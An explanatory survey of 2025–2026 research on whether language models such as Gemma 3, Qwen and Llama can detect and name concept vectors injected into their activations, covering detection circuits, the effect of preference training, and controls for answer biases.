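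Models do seem to retain some information about which concept was injected. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether Qwen-32B could identify a concept that researchers had injected earlier in the conversation. The model identified "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where it was injected, but also gave that answer in 43% of trials with other concepts. "Love" is better evidence, since the model chose it 8.1 times as often when it was injected as when it was not. Cats, bread and death gave little or no signal. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection can leave lasting traces that affect an answer without the model recognising them.

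### How Gemma 3 detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection and naming through Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer open model, using 500 concepts. The researchers used transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with features that are easier to interpret than neurons. With injection at layer 37, detection seems to work as follows:

1. The injection activates "evidence carriers", features in the next few layers that respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. Some relate to the concept, such as geological terms for "granite", while others normally respond to interjections and changes of subject.
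2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features, mostly in layer 45 and later. Gates are active by default and push the model to answer "No".
3. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "Yes".

The researchers tested this account with several interventions.

| Intervention | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the output of layer 45's MLP with its average without injection | 39.0% | 24.2% |
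| Return 200 gates to their values without injection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Copy gate values from an injected run into a run without injection | about 0% | up to 25.1% |

Disabling all the evidence carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled its activity. But there are hundreds of thousands of them, and disabling only the highest-ranked ones reduced detection modestly. No single attention head was essential.

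To study naming separately, the researchers wrote the start of the reply themselves, stating that the model had detected an injected thought, and let the model fill in the concept. It was right 57.7% of the time. Returning the gates to their normal values lowered this only to 46.2%, although the same intervention eliminated about three quarters of detections. Naming improved when the vector was injected in later layers, while detection was best in the middle layers. A bread vector near the end of the model can push it to write "bread" almost directly. To answer whether a thought was injected, the model has to detect that the vector doesn't fit the rest of its activity, which takes more layers.

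### When the ability appears in training

Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, and about as often in trials with one. OLMo-3.1-32B's developers published copies from each stage of training, which lets researchers test when this changes. The model still could not distinguish the two kinds of trial after supervised fine-tuning on example replies, but it could after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one.

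The researchers repeated the DPO stage with 5,000 pairs, after which detections exceeded false alarms by 14.4 percentage points. When they shuffled which reply was the preferred one, the difference was only 0.6 points, and training only on the preferred replies didn't work either. The subject of the pairs mattered little. It is not clear why learning from comparisons has this effect, but part of what Gemma gains in post-training is a strong tendency to answer "No" by default, and without that tendency a "Yes" is weak evidence of detection.

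That default may also hide detections. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a vector trained on 400 concepts raised detection of 100 other concepts by 75 percentage points, without false alarms. The researchers think this vector mainly makes the model more willing to report what it already detects.

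### Finding the position of an injection

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens or nowhere, and the model had to answer with that token's label or "none". This test needs neither a yes-or-no question nor another model as a judge. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no earlier output to read.

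Across six sets of labels, Gemma 3 12B named the right position in 66% of injection trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 44%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These rates would be lower for concepts in general, because the team kept the 300 that worked best in earlier trials. Llama also wrongly reported a position in 37% of trials without an injection.

A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, called "gate heads", affected whether a model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it chose. The team took gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one position and router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another, then copied both into a single run. The models named the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

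The earlier Gemma study found that MLPs mattered most, which is compatible with Zou and colleagues' results. The Gemma experiment kept injecting the concept up to the token where the model gave its answer, while Zou and colleagues' task required information to move from an earlier token to the last one, which only attention can do.

### Is it introspection, bias or a response to anything unusual?

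Simpler processes could produce many of these results. Each makes a prediction that researchers can test.

| Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The injection makes the model say "yes" | "Yes" also becomes more likely for unrelated questions | Ask questions whose correct answer is no |
| The injection makes the model say the concept | The word appears just as often when nobody asks about thoughts | Ask for any word |
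| The model responds to anything unusual | It also reports an injection when only the prompt is strange | Push the concept through the prompt |

Lindsey found that injecting concepts into Opus 4.1 did not increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions. In Gemma 3 27B, researchers subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the result in both directions. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected the injection in both directions. If detection depended only on how far a vector pointed towards "yes", the model would have detected at most one direction in each pair.

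However, the bias can explain results in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injecting concepts into Llama 3.1 8B raised the probability of "yes" as much for questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" as for the question about injected thoughts. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) reports that the same model detected and named 20% of concepts under Lindsey's procedure. A 20% success rate may therefore not be good evidence of detection, since one bias could produce the "yes" and another could produce the concept's name.

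Factual control questions may also be too easy. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen stranger questions with the same framing about half the trials. At one setting, injections led it to report in 29% of coherent replies that it felt it had hands, and to agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. The real evidence comes from some early layers, where it detected its own injections more often than it made any of these errors.

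In an earlier version of their paper, they interpreted the gap between Qwen's reports about itself and its reports about another model as a sign that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt about Qwen reduced the reports just as much as a prompt about another model did, so prompt length could explain the gap.

The best test of the word bias comes from models that also take images. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B a plain grey image and injected a concept while it answered. When asked about injected thoughts, the model detected the injection and named the exact concept in 31.3% of trials. When asked for the first word that came to mind, it gave the concept in only 3.3%. Random vectors of the same size never led to a report, and there were 3 false alarms in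 972 trials. Gemma's result therefore depends on the question about thoughts as well as the injection. But of the five models that allowed this comparison, only Gemma did better when asked about thoughts. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but named only 3.3% of the concepts, fewer than when asked for the first word that came to mind.

To test whether models respond to anything unusual, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. They may have done so because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. But when the researchers added an option for manipulation through the prompt, the models still could not reliably distinguish it from injection, even though the manipulation was written in the prompt.

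Random vectors fail to trigger a report, which shows that a large change isn't enough. Whatever detects the injection must respond to particular directions, even if it also responds to strange prompts.

Researchers disagree about whether this would count as introspection. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspective access if the report depends on the change itself and not on the model's output. Singh and colleagues also require a second-order process. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size, and its reports would be accurate even though it had no such process. The Gemma circuit is far more complex than that rule but appears to do a similar job. It combines evidence that something is unusual and turns off a default answer, and nobody has yet found a part of it that represents "a thought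 about bread".

### From injected thoughts to ordinary ones

An injected concept doesn't fit its context, but a model's ordinary activity usually does. A mechanism that detects poor fit could therefore work well in these experiments without providing any information about the model's usual states.

In image experiments, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concepts at the tokens that represent the image, using vectors taken from pictures. The resulting activity resembled that of a normal image, and Gemma reported seeing the object in almost half the trials and almost never reported an injection. When they injected stronger random vectors at the same tokens, Gemma reported an injection in up to 46% of trials.

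Even when the injection happened during the answer, Gemma often failed to attribute it correctly. Doubling the injection strength raised the share of trials in which Gemma reported seeing the concept from 23% to 51%. Replacing the grey image with a picture of an unrelated object cut correct reports of the injected thought from 34.7% to 2.7%. Asking about the injection before asking about the image reduced correct reports to zero, but adding a vector that promoted "yes" raised them to 38.7%, so the concept was still available. Under another wording, Gemma reported injected thoughts for 93% of pictures when nothing had been injected, such as "temptation" for a picture of an apple.

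Tang and colleagues trained models to report single activations and compared how the models processed natural values and artificially replaced ones. The attention heads that carried information about natural values partly overlapped with those that did so for replaced values. Some of the heads for replaced values became active mainly after an intervention, much like a gate. A model could therefore become good at reporting interventions without becoming equally good at reporting its natural activity.

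Lindsey's aquarium experiment could provide a more natural test, because the strength of the aquarium representation varied from token to token without any injection. Researchers could ask the model where in the sentence it had been thinking about aquariums most and compare its answer with the recorded activations. They could also give a second model only the sentence and the instructions, to see how much of the answer could be guessed.
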